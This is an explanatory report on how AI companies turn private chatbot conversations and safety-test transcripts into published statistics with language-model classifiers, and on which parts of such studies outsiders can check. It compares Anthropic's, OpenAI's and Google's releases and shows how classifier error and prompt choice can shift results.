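# What AI companies should release so that outsiders can check their research

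## How is an AI company's study made, and which parts of it could be released?

AI companies publish research on how people use their products, how those products change work, and whether the underlying models behave safely. Most of this research draws on records that only the company holds, such as users' conversations with a chatbot or the transcripts of safety tests. A company may hold millions of these records, far more than its staff could read, so it sorts them with a classifier, a program that puts each record into a category. The classifier is now usually a language model with a written instruction. Outsiders see the resulting percentages and as much of the method as the company chooses to describe.

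*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic of how people use its Claude models, reported that 57% of the use it studied suggested augmentation, in which the model helps a person do the work, and 43% suggested automation, in which the model does the work with little involvement from the person.

Those figures are shares of conversations, not of workers or hours of work, and the study did not measure whether anyone's job changed. Anthropic drew one million conversations from the Free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, dated 16 to 23 December 2024, and had Claude sort them into five patterns. Two counted as automation: "directive", where the user hands over the whole task, and "feedback loop", where the user keeps pasting error messages back until it works. The other three were task iteration, learning, and validation (asking Claude to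 check work the user has already done), and together they make up the 57%.

In this report, "pipeline" means all the steps from the raw records to the published number. Each step involves a choice that can change the number.

### From conversation to percentage

Anthropic runs these studies with an internal tool, Anthropic Insights, which lets staff study conversations in aggregate without reading them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool, which was then called Clio.

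A study begins with sampling. Tamkin and colleagues used two methods. In one, they drew random replies by Claude and then kept one per conversation, which gives long conversations a higher chance of selection. In the other, they drew conversations directly, so length had no effect. The choice of period also affects what a sample shows. The December 2024 sample ended two days before Christmas, and Handa and colleagues warn that a single week may not represent longer periods. Anthropic (2026) switched to continuous sampling in the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on Claude's use in the economy, and found that personal use rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends.

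Next, the company filters the conversations. Handa and colleagues left out all business customers, including those who reach Claude through their own software. They then had a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judge whether each conversation had any bearing on an occupation. Of the conversations that passed, 23% were not work. The researchers kept them because most still matched an occupational task, as when someone planning their own meals asks a question that a dietitian might answer. That choice is defensible, but it means that "use for dietitians' tasks" includes many people who are not dietitians.

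The classifier then answers questions, which Anthropic calls facets, about each remaining conversation. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), a facet can be as open as "what task is the user working on?" or as narrow as a count of messages, which needs no model. In 2024, Claude 3 Haiku received the transcript and each open question, with instructions to assume neither good nor bad faith, leave out names and other proper nouns, and answer in at most two sentences.

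A facet's wording strongly affects the results at this stage. If a facet requires an answer for every conversation, the model will supply one even when the conversation contains no evidence for it. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a facet about users' attitudes to running, where someone who asks for book recommendations might be recorded as disliking running. When Anthropic let three outside groups design studies in 2026, it withheld one facet from the University of Oxford's results because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased question had produced misleading categories. In its post on that pilot, Anthropic (2026) concedes that such errors are hard to catch when no one can read the conversations.

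Some facets use a rating scale instead of categories. In the June 2026 edition, Claude rated how much autonomy it had in each conversation, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, averaged 0.37 points higher than those in Anthropic's chat and Cowork products. Readers need the written definitions of the scores to know how a 2 differs from a 3, and therefore whether 0.37 points is a large difference.

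Grouping follows. If the facet has fixed answers, the tool simply tallies them. Open-ended answers take longer:

1. A second, smaller model turns each two-sentence summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers arranged so that summaries with similar meanings lie close together.
2. An algorithm called K-means sorts the embeddings into *k* clusters. It places *k* centres among the points, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. The aim is to make the sum of squared distances between points and their centres as small as possible.
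3. Claude names each cluster after seeing 50 summaries from inside it and 50 from just outside.
4. Claude gathers the clusters into broader categories, level by level.

The analyst, not the k-means algorithm, sets the number of clusters, *k*. Tamkin and colleagues keep their values of *k* secret because someone running many fake accounts could use them to work out how much traffic would escape notice. The analyst also sets the target number of broad categories, so a list of "the ten main uses of Claude" has ten entries partly because the analyst asked for about ten. With *L* levels, each level has (*n*<sub>top</sub>/*n*<sub>base</sub>)<sup>1/(*L*−1)</sup> times as many categories as the one below it, so 1,000 base clusters, 10 top categories and three levels give 100 categories in the middle level.

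The names can also mislead. In its 2024 instructions for the broader categories, Anthropic told Claude that names clearly describing harmful behaviour were "slightly preferred", which helps a safety team find abuse. Anthropic now warns researchers that, as a side effect, ordinary legal guidance can be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". Each conversation also goes into only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics.

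For economic studies, the categories come from outside the company. O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's occupational database, describes about 20,000 work activities across more than 900 occupations. Many entries bundle several activities, and Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026) note in *Where can AI be used?* that this often makes it hard to tell which part applies in a given case. The full list was too long for Claude to read at once, so Handa and colleagues arranged it as a tree with 12 branches at the top, 474 in the middle and 19,530 tasks at the bottom. Claude picked a branch at each level until it reached a single task.

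To protect privacy, the tool suppresses small groups before anyone sees the results. Handa and colleagues dropped every task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts, so a task with 14 conversations in a million counted as having no AI use. This affects their finding that only about 4% of occupations showed AI use in at least three quarters of their tasks. A bigger sample would put more tasks above the cut-off even if nobody's behaviour had changed. Handa and colleagues also found that about 36% of occupations had AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, and Anthropic (2026), in the March edition of the Economic Index, put the share of jobs at about 49%. To judge how much of that rise is new use, a reader has to know whether Anthropic pooled several samples for the later figure and what cut-off it applied.

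The final step, counting, also involves choices. Where several occupations share a task, Handa and colleagues divided its conversations equally among them. They also tried counting accounts instead of conversations, and the occupational shares barely changed, so that choice seems to matter little. Grouping the five patterns into two is more debatable. A programmer who spends an hour feeding errors back to Claude is still involved in the work, yet that hour is classed as automation. Moving feedback loops to the other group would change the headline result, even though every conversation kept its original label.

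### The same parts in a safety test

In a safety test, the company creates the records instead of sampling existing ones. It writes or picks a set of tasks, runs the model on them, and keeps the transcripts. The remaining steps are much the same.

| Part | Usage study | Safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Source of records | Sample of users' conversations | Task set given to the model |
| Record | Conversation | Transcript of the model's behaviour |
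| Classifier | Language model with a question | Judge model, which scores the behaviour |
| Scale | For example, autonomy from 1 to 5 | For example, harmfulness from 1 to 5 |
| Cut-off | Smallest group reported | Score at which a transcript counts as a failure |
| Published number | Share of conversations | Share of transcripts that fail |

Tamkin and colleagues used a judge model to check Anthropic's safety classifiers, the programs that flag harmful conversations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored half a million conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, and the researchers treated its scores as correct. When the scores and the flags disagreed, they attributed the disagreement to errors by the classifiers. Some flags were clearly mistakes, such as the frequent ones on combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters. In less obvious cases the judge could be wrong, and a reader would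 need the transcripts to find out.

The pass mark can matter as much as the judge. In a privacy check on the tool, a different judge scored text from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies no one), and 3 or higher passed. A score of 3 meant that the text might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. Someone who thinks that group is too small would set the pass mark at 4, and could get a different failure rate from the same scores.

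### Reproduction, replication and re-analysis

Reproduction means running the same method on the same data to see whether the result is the same. It requires the most from a company: the original records, the exact instructions, the code, the same version of the model, and its settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's answers. Even with all of that, the results will not match exactly. Anthropic states that two runs of its tool on the same data will produce different clusterings, and it recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is. Anyone attempting a reproduction should therefore decide beforehand how closely the results must match. Access to the conversations is a bigger obstacle than money, since Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of analysing 100,000 conversations at $48.81.

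In a replication, researchers ask the same question using new data and the same or a similar method. They need the company's instructions, scales and list of categories, but not its records. They also need a comparable set of conversations, which is hard to find. WildChat, a public collection of about a million real chatbot conversations, contains many requests to write prompts for an image generator, and its mix of uses differs markedly from Claude.ai's. If researchers found 40% augmentation in WildChat where Anthropic had found 57%, the difference in users might explain the whole gap.

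Re-analysis means analyzing the same data in a different way. Sometimes a small table is enough. With the counts for the five patterns, anyone could move feedback loops to the other side of the split and recompute it. But a researcher who wanted to define "learning" more strictly would need the conversations themselves.

### What a company could release, from least to most revealing

Of the parts a company could release, a description of the method reveals the least. It covers the dates, products, exclusions, sampling rule, models and cut-offs. Readers can use it to spot claims that go beyond the data, such as a statement about the economy based on one week of consumer accounts. They can also see when a trend between two reports may come from a change of method. They cannot use it to check whether the classifier classified anything correctly.

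If a company releases its classifier's instructions and the definitions of its scales, outsiders can check them for leading questions, overlapping categories and missing "none of these" options, and can try the instructions on public conversations. Tamkin and colleagues printed the wording of their concern scale, which shows that "a heated but civil debate about politics" rates a 2 rather than a 1. A group of users who argue about politics will therefore look slightly more concerning than a group that talks about films.

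Validation results compare the classifier's answers with people's to show how often it errs and in which direction. A single accuracy figure doesn't show the direction. Handa and colleagues checked 150 conversations and found that the classifier had chosen the best label for 90.7% of them, which leaves about 14 errors. If all 14 were augmentation mislabelled as automation, the 57% share for augmentation would be about nine points too low; if they were all mix-ups between learning and task iteration, that share would not change. A table comparing people's labels with the classifier's would show which errors occurred. Readers should also learn which questions the validation covered and where the sample came from (here, conversations on which users had sent feedback, which may not be typical). The accuracy figures in the 2024 paper apply to the topics of conversations, and Anthropic warns against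 citing them for judgments about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions.

Releasing the code lets outsiders find mundane errors that are probably common, such as duplicates that were never removed, blank answers dropped from the denominator, or a filter that runs before a step it should follow. Written descriptions tend to omit these details. Outsiders can also use the code to run the whole pipeline on public data, though that won't show them what went wrong on the private data.

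Aggregate data are the counts and shares for each group, without the records. They allow outsiders to check the arithmetic, try other groupings, and see whether one large category, such as coding, drives an average. A finer breakdown lets outsiders test more, but it also creates more small groups that the company will want to suppress. If the classifier mislabelled conversations, the counts will be wrong, and outsiders cannot detect the error from the counts alone.

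Only individual records let an outsider read a conversation and check its label, or run a different classifier over the whole set. Ai2, a non-profit AI institute, released the full text of queries and the interaction logs behind *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?*, a study of more than 250,000 queries. A company could instead publish one row per conversation, with the labels but no text. Researchers could then count how often any two labels occur together, but they could not check whether the labels were right. Even full transcripts don't show what users do outside the chat. Handa and colleagues could not see whether people used Claude's answers unchanged or reworked them elsewhere, so they note that the true share of augmentation may be higher. To find out, someone would have to ask the users or watch them work.

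## What have companies released so far?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish figures on how people use their chatbots, but none has released the underlying conversations, so outsiders can't reproduce these figures from the original data. They can make narrower checks, such as re-analysing a company's tables or running its classifier instructions on public conversations. The number of checks they can make varies by company.

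Anthropic has published its Economic Index since February 2025. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans. OpenAI (2026) then launched Signals, a set of downloadable statistics on ChatGPT use, and promised to update it every quarter. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14.65 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026, drawn from the Gemini app, AI Mode in Google's search engine, and the Gemini API, which programmers use to send requests to the model.

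| Part of the study | Anthropic Economic Index | *How People Use ChatGPT* | OpenAI Signals | Google ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of method | Yes | Yes | Brief | Yes, detailed |
| Classifier instructions | Definitions of categories | Four of five | Definitions of some categories | Described in prose |
| Validation results | Yes, in the first paper | Yes | None in the launch document | Yes |
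| Code or test data | Notebook that works from the tables | 100,000 labelled public messages | None in the launch document | None announced |
| Aggregate data | Downloadable tables | Figures in the paper | Downloadable tables, with noise added | Interactive charts |
| Individual records | No | No | No | No |
| What outsiders can do | Re-analyse the aggregates | Re-run four classifiers on public messages | Re-analyse the aggregates | Read off results |

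### Anthropic's tables

When Anthropic (2025) launched the Index, it offered the public "the dataset used for this analysis", which consists of tables of results. The public folder for the March 2025 edition, *EconomicIndex* (Anthropic, 2025), is 10.3 megabytes. One file gives the share of conversations for each O\*NET task, and another splits each task between automation and augmentation. The file with the overall split is 197 bytes, about two lines of text.

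Even a file that small lets a reader regroup the patterns. Feedback loops made up 14.8% of conversations in the first edition, so counting them as augmentation raises the augmentation share from 57% to 72%.

The March 2025 folder also contains a "replication" notebook, a file of code that readers can run. The folder holds no conversations, so the notebook starts from the finished tables. Readers can use it to check only whether Anthropic's charts follow from its counts.

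Later releases cover more. In September 2025 Anthropic published separate tables for Claude.ai and its API, each covering one week in August. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) added measures of the user's and Claude's skills, the complexity of the task, Claude's autonomy, Claude's success, and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal life. By March 2026 Anthropic was also offering data on how exposed each job is to AI. Even the files with "raw" in their names contain aggregated data.

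The licences let outsiders re-use both the data and the code. According to a copy of the dataset card on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, Anthropic releases the data under a CC-BY licence, which allows any use with credit, and the code under the similarly permissive MIT licence.

The data that Anthropic describes sharing for the June 2026 edition are too coarse to check some of its findings. They are monthly aggregates, but the opening chapter relies on hourly and daily records. It reports, for example, that recipe requests are 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average, and that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April as on an average day in May. Outsiders cannot recompute either peak from monthly data. The edition also links the survey answers of about 9,700 people to samples of their own Claude sessions, and finds that those who delegate most are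 the most optimistic about their pay and job prospects. To check that, an outsider would need data with one row per person.

In July 2026, Anthropic added a connector that lets anyone ask Claude questions about the Index, such as which occupations use AI most (Anthropic, 2026). The connector helps people who don't work with data files, but it draws on the same tables. The files remain free to download and are still the better source for checking a finding.

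### Changes between Anthropic's editions

Comparing figures across editions of the Index requires checking how each edition defines them. The first edition put augmentation at 57.4% and automation at 42.6%, which add up to 100%. In a later edition, Appel and colleagues put the starting point, dated January 2025, at 56% and 41%, which add up to 97%. Probably about 3% of conversations fitted none of the five patterns, and the first edition left them out of the total while the later one included them. The figures are consistent with this, since 97% of 57.4 is 55.7 and 97% of 42.6 is 41.3.

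The discrepancy is small, but so are the changes the Index tracks. The automation share was 45% in November 2025, up 2.4 points from the starting figure in the first edition, or 4 points from the one in Appel and colleagues.

The boundary between feedback loops, which count as automation, and task iteration, which counts as augmentation, may also have moved. In 2025 Anthropic defined a feedback loop as "task completion guided by environmental feedback" and task iteration as a "collaborative refinement process". The June 2026 edition illustrates the feedback loop with a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual, which looks like task iteration by the 2025 definitions. Anthropic may just have chosen a poor example, but if Claude now classifies such conversations as feedback loops, part of any rise in automation since 2025 comes from relabelling. To find out, a reader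 would have to compare the exact instructions Claude received for each edition.

The abstract of the paper by Handa and colleagues refers to over four million conversations, while Anthropic's announcement of the same study gives about one million. A release should state the number of conversations used for each result.

### OpenAI's instructions and statistics

OpenAI's 2025 paper is more useful for checking classifiers than for re-analysing results. Chatterji and colleagues used five classifiers and published the instructions for four of them in an appendix. These four label whether a message concerns work, whether the user is asking, doing or expressing something, which of 24 topics the message covers, and which of 332 O\*NET work activities it matches.

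Readers can see from the wording how the work classifier defines work. It checks whether the user's last message seems "likely to be related to doing some work/employment", with "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of something else. The paper also describes the model's input, which is the message and the ten before it, each cut off at 5,000 characters. The earlier messages are included because a request such as "10 more" can't be understood on its own.

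OpenAI also provides 100,000 public WildChat messages with the labels its classifiers gave them. An outsider can send the same messages and instructions to the same model, GPT-5 mini, and count how often the labels agree. This would reproduce the classifier's behavior on public data, but it couldn't confirm that 73% of ChatGPT messages in June 2025 had nothing to do with work, because that figure depends on private messages and on an internal OpenAI tool that removes personal details first.

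OpenAI withholds the instruction for the fifth classifier, which judges from the user's next message whether the user was satisfied. In the methods section, OpenAI promises the exact text of all five instructions, but in a later footnote it says, without giving a reason, that it does not disclose this one. Several findings depend on this classifier, including that good interactions were more than four times as common as bad ones by July 2025 and that "asking" messages were rated better than "doing" messages.

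The missing wording could affect that second finding. Someone who has asked for a draft will often follow up with "make it shorter", while someone who has asked a factual question has less to correct. If the classifier counts a request for changes as dissatisfaction, "doing" messages will look worse even when users are happy with the result. Chatterji and colleagues report that users' own ratings also favour "asking", which makes it less likely that the classifier accounts for the whole difference, but readers still can't tell how much it accounts for.

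The paper's findings on occupations are even harder to reproduce. OpenAI had a vendor match about 130,000 users to public information about their jobs and education. The vendor held the data in a "clean room", a system that let the researchers run only approved calculations and returned no results for groups of fewer than 100 users. The vendor deleted the data when the study ended, so even OpenAI would have to assemble the data again to repeat this analysis.

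Signals, which followed in February 2026, makes up for some of the missing tables. It covers use over time and by age, country and, for some countries, region. It also gives the share of messages related to work and the kinds of work involved, but contains no message text. OpenAI leaves out small groups and applies differential privacy, adding a measured amount of random noise so that nobody can trace a statistic back to a person. The noise matters little for a national total but could hide a small difference between two small groups. Signals covers only consumer accounts, and OpenAI acknowledges that the data probably under-represent use at work.

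Outsiders have already used such figures. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), a study unrelated to Google's ATLAS, compared its own estimates of which work AI affects with public ChatGPT figures for July 2024 to June 2026. Across types of work activity, the share of tasks it rated as materially exposed to AI correlated weakly (0.26) with work-related messages over the whole period, and its correlation with messages of all kinds in the second quarter of 2026 was about zero. The researchers could see that the relationship was specific to work only because the figures counted work-related messages separately.

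OpenAI's age groups also changed between its two releases. The 2025 paper reports that users aged 18 to 25 sent about 46% of the messages from users who gave their age. The youngest group in Signals is 18 to 24, so a reader who combined the two series would see young people's share drop partly because 25-year-olds had moved to an older group.

### Google's report

Google explains its method at length but gives outsiders few ways to test it. A Gemini classifier first separates work from other uses. Gemini then summarises each interaction, and a tool called OCTO groups the summaries into 550,407 clusters. A small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, assigns each cluster to an O\*NET task or to an activity from the American Time Use Survey, a government survey of how people spend their days. The options are listed in random order each time because language models tend to favour some positions in a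 list. Iscenko and colleagues describe the instructions in prose. They explain, for example, that "work" excludes job-seeking, interview preparation and academic study, but the methods appendix doesn't include the exact wording of that instruction.

Google's *AI & Economy Research Program* has a report and interactive charts on its web page, but only a small team at Google can use the final dataset. Outsiders can therefore look up results but not re-analyze the data.

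Google could release more without releasing conversations. Its final dataset excludes the original text, the individual summaries, and every cluster with fewer than ten users. Anthropic already published cluster-level data in March 2025. Google's clusters are small, averaging about 27 interactions, so a table with broader groups might be safer.

Google's test data would be easier to share because it involves no real users. To measure its classifier's accuracy, Google had Gemini write 16,050 work-related and 2,751 other interactions, each with a known correct category. Iscenko and colleagues warn that text written by Gemini may be unusually easy for a Gemini classifier to sort. With the test set, outsiders could check whether another company's classifier did worse.

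### Comparing one company with another

Companies can use the same name for figures that measure different things. Google reports that attempts to automate a task from end to end make up less than 10% of AI conversations in "non-routine cognitive" work, such as design or testing hypotheses. Anthropic classed 45% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 as automation. Some of that gap may reflect different users and kinds of work, but the categories also differ. Google's "partial drafting and generation" category could well include a request to draft a memo, while Anthropic gives a request for a full memo as an example of automation.

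Figures for coding are also hard to compare. Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned programming, compared with 33% for Claude. They attribute the gap partly to differences between the two products' users and partly to what each figure covers. The Claude figure includes only conversations that might involve an occupational task, while the ChatGPT figure includes all messages, even recipes and small talk.

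The companies share some categories. OpenAI sorted messages into O\*NET work activities in much the same way as Microsoft did in *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a study of about 200,000 Copilot conversations. Anthropic and Google both use the more specific O\*NET tasks. A common list makes results easier to compare, but two classifiers can still put the same conversation in different categories.

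Running every company's classifier on the same public conversations is the direct way to separate differences between users from differences between classifiers. Companies may already have done most of this for one question, whether a message is related to work. OpenAI has published its work labels for 100,000 WildChat messages, and Google had people check its work classifier on a sample from WildChat. OpenAI's classifier put the work share of ChatGPT messages at 27% in June 2025, while Google found 14% for Gemini and AI Mode in April 2026. If Google ran its classifier on the same 100,000 messages and published the labels, anyone could see how much of that difference comes from the definition of work.

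### Why the companies publish

The companies give similar reasons for publishing. Anthropic wants researchers to build on its findings and argues that a good policy response will need many perspectives. OpenAI argues that governments, employers and teachers are basing decisions on "speculation and anecdotes", and hopes that Signals will support "independent analysis, scrutiny, and better public understanding". Google's *Understanding the AI economy* (Iscenko and Strand, 2026) says that society needs evidence to guide its decisions.

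These are good reasons, and they support releasing more than the companies do now. A government that plans training programmes around these figures needs to know whether the classifier can tell work from study. The companies also have a stake in what readers conclude. Google found no support in its data for the claim that AI is about to displace white-collar workers on a massive scale, a welcome result for a company that sells AI. The finding may well be right, and Google warns that it is early, but the conflict of interest is a reason to let others test it.

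### How outside scorers rate the companies

The best-known outside rating is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives companies a point for each of 100 kinds of information they make public. In the 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues report an average score of 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored in the middle. The companies were least open about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and how people use their models and what effects that use has.

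Some of the fall from 58 to 40 may come from harder questions and a different set of companies, because the 2025 edition added indicators, including some on usage data, and scored several companies for the first time. The scores also predate OpenAI Signals and Google's ATLAS.

This kind of score measures whether a company disclosed information, not whether the information is correct. A company could earn a point for publishing usage statistics even if its classifier had mislabelled a third of the conversations. The index also covers whether outsiders could reproduce a company's model evaluations, but a point for that doesn't mean anyone has tried. The index rates a company's practices around its flagship model, so a reader who wants to know whether a particular study can be checked has to look at what the company released with that study.

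## How much can the choice of classifier or scale change a result?

A classifier that labels 99% of conversations correctly can still overestimate a rare category's share, giving a figure more than seven times too high. Most conversations fall outside the category, so even a small error rate among them can produce more false alarms than there are real cases.

### The arithmetic of misclassification

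Two rates describe a classifier's errors. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of conversations in a category that the classifier puts there. Specificity (Sp) is the share of conversations outside the category that it leaves out. If the true share is *p*, the classifier reports a share *q*:

*q* = Se·*p* + (1 − Sp)(1 − *p*)

Suppose that 1,500 of a million conversations (0.15%) involve harm, and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. It would find 1,350 of the 1,500 harmful conversations, but it would also flag 9,985 of the 998,500 others. The company would report a harm rate of 1.13% instead of 0.15%, and about 88% of the flagged conversations would be mistakes.

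Solving the equation for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = (*q* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

To use the correction, a reader needs the reported share and either both error rates or a table comparing the classifier's labels with people's. A single accuracy figure isn't enough. The reader also needs to know how many human labels each rate is based on, because for rare categories the correction is very sensitive to specificity. If the specificity in the example were 99.2% instead of 99%, the corrected share would be 0.37% instead of 0.15%. At 98.8%, the formula gives a negative share, which is impossible. To estimate specificity to within 0.2 percentage points, people would have to label roughly 10,000 conversations outside the category.

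Classifier errors also distort the measured shares of common categories, though less than those of rare ones. If the classifier behind OpenAI's 27% work share had 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the true share would be about 21%.

A low reported share limits how high the classifier's false-alarm rate can be. Chatterji and colleagues found that 0.4% of ChatGPT messages were games and role play, and 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection. The false-alarm rate for role play can't be much above 0.4%, or false alarms alone would exceed the reported share. The figures don't limit how many cases the classifier missed, but even if it caught only half of the messages about relationships, the true share would be below 4%. The finding that this use is small therefore holds even if the classifier is fairly inaccurate. It conflicts with an earlier estimate, based on online posts and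 articles, that therapy and companionship were the leading use of generative AI.

### Errors that fall unevenly

Many of the more interesting findings compare groups, such as occupations, countries or months. If the classifier has the same error rates in both groups, it multiplies the gap between them by sensitivity + specificity − 1. If both are 90%, a true gap of ten points appears as a gap of eight in the same direction.

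Errors distort a comparison between groups more when they fall mainly on one group. Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 conversations, of which 20% are about work. The classifier makes no mistakes in the first group but labels 100 leisure conversations in the second as work. It is 95% accurate overall, but it reports a false gap between the groups, with work shares of 20% and 30%.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) describe the general form of this problem for economists in *Large Language Models*. They start from the measurement researchers would make with unlimited time and money, usually by having an expert read every text. A language model's label is a cheap substitute for that measurement. If errors in the labels are related to what the researchers are studying, such as a user's country, the estimate will be biased, even if the labels are accurate on average. A larger sample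 doesn't remove the bias, because the labels on the added conversations have the same pattern of errors.

When Ludwig and colleagues applied language models to questions in finance and political economy, switching models or rewording the instruction changed the size of estimates, their statistical significance and even their sign. They recommend using a validation sample, a small set of texts that people have labelled, because researchers can't know the size or pattern of the model's errors without one. Researchers use the sample to measure how the errors vary with the thing they are studying, then subtract the resulting bias from the estimate. Ludwig and colleagues report that combining the model's labels with the human ones in this way often gives a more precise estimate than using the human labels alone.

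This check is needed even when a model scores high on standard AI tests. Ludwig and colleagues cite a model that could reliably work out (9/5)*x* + 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but not (7/5)*x* + 31. So someone who has seen a model do well on one task may misjudge how it will do on a similar one.

### How often another model or instruction changes the conclusion

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this problem. In the paper, "LLM hacking" means reaching a wrong conclusion because of how a researcher set up the language model, whether on purpose or by accident.

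The researchers collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science datasets that already had human labels. One task, for example, was to judge whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They had 18 models label the texts, using five to seven versions of the instruction for each task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses a researcher might pose, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression with the human labels and with the model's labels, and checked whether both led to the same conclusion at the usual 5% significance level.

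The overall error rate in the table gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference according to the human labels.

| Labels from | Overall error rate | Finds a difference where there is none | Misses a real difference | Reverses a real difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% |
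| Random labels | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% |

The smallest Llama model did barely better than random labels, and the best models were wrong in almost a third of cases. The risk of a wrong conclusion varied by task, from about 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some tasks on ideology and factual accuracy. Baumann and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both missed cases and false alarms. The risk could be high even when accuracy was high. On one task it was 50% with an F1 score of 0.93.

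Someone who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the right model and instruction. Where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and instruction produced a significant one in 94% of cases. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination reversed it in 68% of cases. Limiting the choice to the seven best models still allowed a false positive in about 70% of cases. A reader who sees only the final instruction can't tell how many versions the researchers tried.

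These rates don't mean that a third of the figures in company reports are wrong, because most usage reports publish shares, not significance tests, and Baumann and colleagues count it as an error even when a result moves just across the 5% line. Errors were most common near that line, where the false-positive rate approached 70%, but they remained substantial far from it. In one respect, though, the test was easier for the models than a company's own data would be, because the researchers removed texts on which the human labellers disagreed, while a company has to classify its ambiguous conversations too.

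The results on effect size matter more for usage reports. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated difference between groups was off by about 41% on average, so a true gap of ten points would come out about four points too high or too low. The margin of sampling error is much smaller, at about 0.1 points for a share of 57% in a random sample of a million conversations.

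The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones can fail in the same way. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, tested models including GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4. In one task, the models labeled tweets by members of the US Congress as civil or uncivil, and the researchers used the labels to estimate the difference between the parties. The coefficient for Republicans was negative with human labels, meaning less incivility, but positive with all ten combinations of model and instruction, and eight of those ten results were statistically significant. On two other tasks, on political threats and negative campaign advertisements, the best models came close to the human result. The researchers could tell which tasks the models handled well only because they had human labels for all the data.

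Agreement between two language models is weaker evidence that a label is correct than it seems, because both can make the same mistakes. In the tweet data, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera took each pair of models and counted the tweets that at least one of them got wrong. On average, both models were wrong on 52% of those tweets. If their errors had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 13%. If OpenAI's and Google's classifiers agreed on a set of public conversations, they could still both be wrong, so someone would need to label a sample by hand.

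Baumann and colleagues found that using just 100 human labels and no model labels kept false positives to around 10%, but a sample that small misses many real differences. Using human labels to correct the model's labels can raise the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. In the tweet data, correcting the best model's labels with a 10% hand-labelled sample gave a wider margin of error than using the hand labels alone. This result is less encouraging than the one Ludwig and colleagues report, and suggests that a poor classifier may add little to the human labels used to correct it.

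### How the classifiers behind usage studies were checked

The validations behind published usage studies are small. A Stanford group designed facets for Anthropic's 2026 pilot with outside researchers (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, 2026). For each facet, the group hand-labelled ten WildChat conversations and compared its labels with those of Claude Haiku 4.5. The labels agreed 56% of the time. The group then studied the disagreements and rewrote the instructions until agreement on the same conversations reached 100%.

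Rewriting an instruction after seeing its errors is good practice, but the final score then shows only that the team found wording that fits those ten conversations. A fair test would need new ones, and even then ten out of ten would prove little. A classifier with 74% accuracy gets ten in a row right about one time in twenty (0.74<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.05), so a perfect score on ten conversations could not rule out an accuracy that low at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out an accuracy below 95% would take 59 correct answers in a row.

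Shao and colleagues also ran their facets on 10,000 WildChat conversations and measured how evenly the answers spread across the categories, on a scale from 0 (every conversation got the same label) to 1 (all labels were equally common). Several facets scored between 0.75 and 0.80. This check can reveal a facet that puts nearly everything in one category, but it can't detect wrong labels, because even labels assigned at random would score close to 1.

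The group received only aggregate data, so it could not check its labels against the Claude.ai conversations, and it expects some misclassification. Moderate errors may not matter much for a large result, such as its finding that people led the work in 72% of conversations. Its comparison of 19 countries is more vulnerable to them. In countries that score higher on an index of governments' readiness for AI, users more often sought to understand Claude's answers (a correlation of 0.54) and less often used them directly (−0.46, with a *p*-value of 0.049, just under the 5% threshold). If the classifier is more accurate in some languages than others, that could account for part of either correlation, and ten conversations per facet are too few to test this.

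In OpenAI's study, Chatterji and colleagues compared their classifiers with human judgments on a larger sample of 149 WildChat conversations. They also measured how well people agreed with one another using kappa, a statistic that is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.46 for the topic of a conversation, a level researchers usually call moderate, and 0.13 for whether the user was satisfied.

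People reading the same conversation barely agree on whether the user was satisfied (a kappa of 0.13), so there is no reliable set of correct answers from which to calculate the classifier's sensitivity and specificity. A better model can't solve this problem. OpenAI's four-to-one ratio of good to bad interactions depends on this judgment, which outsiders can't inspect because OpenAI also withholds the classifier's instruction.

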